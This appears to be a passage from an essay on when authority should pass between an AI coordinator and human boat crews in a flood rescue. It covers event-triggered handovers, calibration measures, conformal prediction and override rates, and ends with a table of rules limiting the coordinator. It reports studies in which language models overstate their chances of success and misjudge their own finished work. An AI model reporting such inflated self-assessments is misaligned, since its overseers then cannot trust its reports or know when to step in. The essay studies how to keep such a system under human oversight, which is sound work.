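Authority can shift when an agreed event happens, so no one has to judge who is doing well. Many civilian drones already work this way and fly back to their launch point if they lose the radio signal. The help that always came in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues was a simple version of this. It started at a fixed point in the mission and nearly doubled the share of moves that people noticed. An event can also give a machine more authority, as with the drones in Ukraine that could finish an attack after losing contact.

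Authority can shift at an event that both sides have agreed on in advance and can recognise without talking to each other. If crew B and the coordinator have agreed that two unanswered reports put the crew in charge of its own landings, the crew can tell from the time that the coordinator has reached the same conclusion. The rule has to count acknowledgements instead of messages sent, or a crew whose transmitter has failed might keep believing that the coordinator can hear it.

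The main weakness, as Parasuraman and colleagues point out, is that somebody has to anticipate the events. The list therefore needs a general clause for surprises like the missing bridge, such as "anyone who finds that something the plan depends on is missing may stop following that part of the plan".

This arrangement is simple, but little evidence supports it. None of the experiments above tied a machine's authority to the age of its reports. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a newer simulation for studying how to move tasks between people and machines according to workload, fatigue, trust and other factors, but its data come from a pilot study.

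### Can a coordinator tell when it is likely to be wrong?

The simplest trigger would be the coordinator's own confidence. The coordinator could give orders when it was sure and make suggestions when it wasn't. That works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the coordinator is right.

Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups predictions with similar confidence. It compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that came true, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in the group. If a coordinator is 90 per cent confident that each of 100 landing places is usable, and 70 of them are, its error is 0.20. The Brier score penalises confident errors heavily because it squares the difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A prediction made with 90 per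 cent confidence scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a coordinator's confidence a good trigger for shifting authority. If seven landing places in ten are usable and the coordinator reports 70 per cent confidence for every one, its calibration error is zero, but its scores don't distinguish the usable places from the unusable ones. Researchers also measure discrimination, usually as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 being the score expected from a coin toss.

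Language models have done poorly both at predicting whether they will succeed at a task and at judging whether finished work is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them, and every model was overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 harder tasks, then had a second copy of each model estimate whether the finished work was correct.

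| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The models' confidence fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A coordinator that gave up authority when its confidence fell would therefore do so late in every operation, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

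Telling the checking model to look for faults helped somewhat. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. However, the GPT model became less confident in general and was no better at telling good work from bad.

Those models are old, and newer ones may judge themselves better, but *Blind Spots* (October 2026) still found that every model it tested on computer tasks was overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. On a harder set of tasks, all the models predicted less success, but their actual success rates fell further, so the gap grew by 2 or 3 points. That increase is small, but it is in the wrong direction for a safety trigger, and the harder tasks were still of a familiar kind. A coordinator that treats the bridges on its map as permanent has no reason to lower its confidence at all when one falls.

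Training can improve a model's predictions of its own failure. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating at each step how likely it was to finish a simulated household task. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained model could identify which tasks it tended to fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. To help crew B, the flood coordinator would need to detect that the current school evacuation is going wrong, not just that school evacuations often do.

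### Asking for help at a chosen error rate

A method called conformal prediction gets useful warnings even from a badly calibrated model. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it to decide when a robot should act and when it should ask a person.

Suppose the flood coordinator has records of 99 past landings where the right choice is known, and its owners will accept one error in ten. They look up how much confidence it gave the right choice each time and find the level reached in 90 of the 99 cases, say 20 per cent. In a new case, the coordinator keeps every option to which it gives at least 20 per cent. If it gives the bridge 60 per cent, the church 30 and a jetty 10, the bridge and the church both remain, so it asks. If it gives the bridge 85 per cent and the others less than 20, only the bridge remains, so it goes ahead.

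The right choice will be among the remaining options at least 90 per cent of the time on average, however unreliable the model's confidence is, but a worse model has to ask for help more often. In tests based on kitchen chores with a target of 85 per cent, one model made the right plan 87 per cent of the time and asked for help in 67 per cent of cases. A weaker model was right just as often but asked for help in 86 per cent of cases.

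A robot arm sorting toy food had a target of getting 75 per cent of its plans right. It got 76 per cent right by asking for help at 58 per cent of steps, compared with 41 per cent without help. If a system directing forty boats had to make a decision for each boat every ten minutes and asked for help at the same rate, an official would get 139 questions an hour, more than two a minute. An organisation could have the system ask the crews instead, or let it ask less often and accept more errors where a mistake only wastes fuel.

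The guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If every bridge was standing in the recorded cases, the guarantee no longer holds after a flood knocks some down. The coordinator may then be 95 per cent confident in a bridge that no longer exists, find only one option above its limit and send the crew there without asking. Ren and colleagues added "an option not listed here" to every list so that a robot can indicate that none of the other options may be right. This helps only if the model gives that option enough weight.

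Even when the assumption holds, the method only guarantees an average error rate. If missing bridges make up one case in fifty, a coordinator could get all of them wrong and still err in fewer than one case in ten overall. Updating the records during the flood would help with gradual change, but not with the first bridge to collapse. The method also assumes that the person who answers is right and that the model's description of the scene includes everything relevant, and neither is a safe assumption on a river at night.

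### Signals from outside the coordinator

Because a coordinator's confidence is least trustworthy during a surprise, its authority should depend mainly on things that somebody can observe without asking it.

A report's age is the easiest thing to check, and a fluent explanation can't change it. An organisation can also use the theory to set a time limit. In the model of two crews that share buses, when coordination between the crews matters moderately, orders work better than letting each crew decide alone only while the coordinator's signal explains more than 75 per cent of the variation in conditions. If a fresh map explains 90 per cent and its accuracy by this measure halves every three hours, it falls below 75 per cent after about 47 minutes. This rate of decay is invented, but an organisation could estimate the real one by comparing old maps with what crews later found. Different facts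 need different limits, since a hill stays put while a current changes within minutes. Checking age won't catch a fresh report that is false, or a bridge that collapses five minutes after a drone photographs it.

Conflicting reports can expose false information if the reports are independent. Asking several AI models is a poor substitute for asking several crews. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted whether each task would succeed before they started work. All three agreed in 87 per cent of cases, but only 13 per cent of those agreements were correct. When the researchers told them to look for problems, they agreed in 44 per cent of cases and were right in 38 per cent of those. Agreement can mean that everybody has made the same assumption, so one first-hand report that a bridge is gone should outweigh any number of reports from crews who have only read the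 map.

A rising rate of overrides is the broadest signal, because crews can refuse an order for reasons that nobody anticipated. If crews normally decline one assignment in twenty and decide independently, six or more refusals in a round of forty assignments would occur by chance only about once in 70 rounds. Tired crews also refuse more, so a rise is a reason to ask what has changed before concluding that the map is wrong. A low rate proves little, since the people who followed a robot through smoke after watching it get lost would have recorded no overrides.

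Override rates are also slow to reveal a problem. Crew B is only one boat, so the coordinator would have to send several others to the missing bridge before the rate rose. Crews should therefore give a reason with each refusal, and the coordinator should act at once on a reason such as "the bridge is gone." Counting overrides works better for problems that affect many crews slightly, such as a current that is a little stronger everywhere than the coordinator estimated.

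### Handing over at the worst moment

One objection is that all these triggers shift authority from the machine to people when the situation is hardest, and those people may not be ready. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected when iced-up instruments gave inconsistent speeds. That was a sensible response to bad information, but the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night, and they stalled the aircraft.

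Onnasch's comparison of experiments supports the objection, since people who had relied on more automation did worse when it failed. According to *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, people's minds also wander when automation does everything for long periods. Taking over can also be slow. In a 2017 driving simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers needed about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening.

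It would be much slower for an official at headquarters. If she needed one minute to understand each boat's position, passengers and problems, forty boats would take her forty minutes, and the first ones would have moved by then. Designers can help her catch up with a quick replay of recent events and a timeline with the important ones marked. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* mentions both as aids for drone supervisors returning from an interruption. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues ran four experiments with 80 people managing several robots, and the results suggest that tools for directing people's attention are useful. But if the coordinator has wrongly drawn a bridge as standing, a replay won't show her the mistake.

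The better reply to the objection is that authority can go to the crews instead of to her. They are already steering, talking to passengers and looking at the water. The pilots of flight 447 had to take over a task that a machine had been doing, but a helmsman who is no longer ordered to land at a particular place has to take over only the choice of where to land, and can see most of what matters to that choice.

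This reply works only for local decisions. Crew B can't see whether another boat is about to enter a narrow channel from the other end, and if forty crews all took charge, they could collide. For decisions that affect everyone, crews should fall back on a simple standing rule, such as giving priority to boats going downstream. Crews that lose contact also have only the forecast and plan they left with. An exhausted crew of beginners may still choose badly, so their best fallback may be to return to the last safe place.

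### The flood, hour by hour

An event-triggered scheme for the two boats needs only a few rules, which a named official approves before they leave.

- The coordinator may order boats through the channel in a set sequence while it has their current positions. Without contact, boats going downstream have priority.
- It may assign a landing place, subject to refusal, only if somebody has seen the place within the past hour. Otherwise it may only propose one.
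- It may forbid a landing place when it has evidence of a danger that crews can't see. A crew in immediate danger may break any order and explain later.
- Two reports in a row without an acknowledgement put a crew in charge of its own boat, within the purpose and limits of its original order.
- If anyone reports that something the plan relies on is missing, all instructions that rely on similar things become advice until somebody has checked them.
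- Authority falls at once, but it returns only when the coordinator has fresh information and the crew has confirmed the change.

The last rule prevents the back-and-forth that troubled the robot's drivers. In the table below, both boats leave at noon with a map from six in the morning.

| Time and event | What the AI orders | What it only proposes | What crews may refuse | What crews must report |
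|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon: the map is six hours old, but the radios work | The sequence through the channel | The bridge as crew B's landing place | Going to their street or school, if they give a reason; any landing place | Position every ten minutes; the state of a landing place before anyone gets off |
| 1 pm: crew B's radio fails, and by 1.20 two reports have gone unanswered | Crew A's turn in the channel; nothing for crew B | Landing places for crew A | Crew A as before; crew B decides for itself within its limits | Crew B keeps trying the radio and notes where it leaves people |
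| 2 pm: crew B finds the bridge gone; gauges show the church ground flooding by 5 pm | Crew A must not land at the church | Other landing places for crew A; two likely pick-up points for the buses | Crew A may refuse anything except the channel sequence and the church ban | Crew A reports any sight of crew B |
| 3 pm: a bus driver reports that the bridge is gone | The church ban and the channel sequence | Every landing place that depends on a bridge, marked as unchecked | Any task that depends on a bridge | Anything that differs from the map, even if it seems unimportant |
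| 4 pm: crew A has given crew B a spare radio, and a drone has photographed the river | The church ban and the channel sequence, now for both boats | New routes that nobody has tried | The landing places the AI now assigns, if they give a reason | Crew B repeats its new task back and says where its passengers are |

At 2 pm no one can tell crew B about the church, but the crew's order forbids landing on ground cut off by water, which rules the church out. The crew lands where a road climbs out of the flood. The coordinator doesn't treat the crew's silence as agreement to land at the bridge, so it sends one bus to the bridge and another to that road. The second bus finds the passengers, and the driver of the first finds that the bridge is gone.

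None of this required the coordinator to recognize that its map might be wrong. Because the map was old, the coordinator could only propose the bridge as a landing place. Crew B took charge when the radio went dead, and a person who could see the river reported the surprise. If a drone had photographed the bridge at 11.30, shortly before it fell, the coordinator could have assigned it as a landing place at noon. Crew B could still have gone elsewhere, because it could refuse the assignment and the dead radio had put it in charge.

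The scheme would have failed if the road crew B chose had also been about to flood. The coordinator would have known that from the gauges, but the crew would not, and the order's limit covered only ground that was already cut off. Sending a forecast with the crew at noon reduces this risk, but a second radio on each boat would reduce it more. If the radio fails while the bridge is still standing, the scheme has little effect, because crew B knows the buses are waiting at the bridge and will probably land there anyway.
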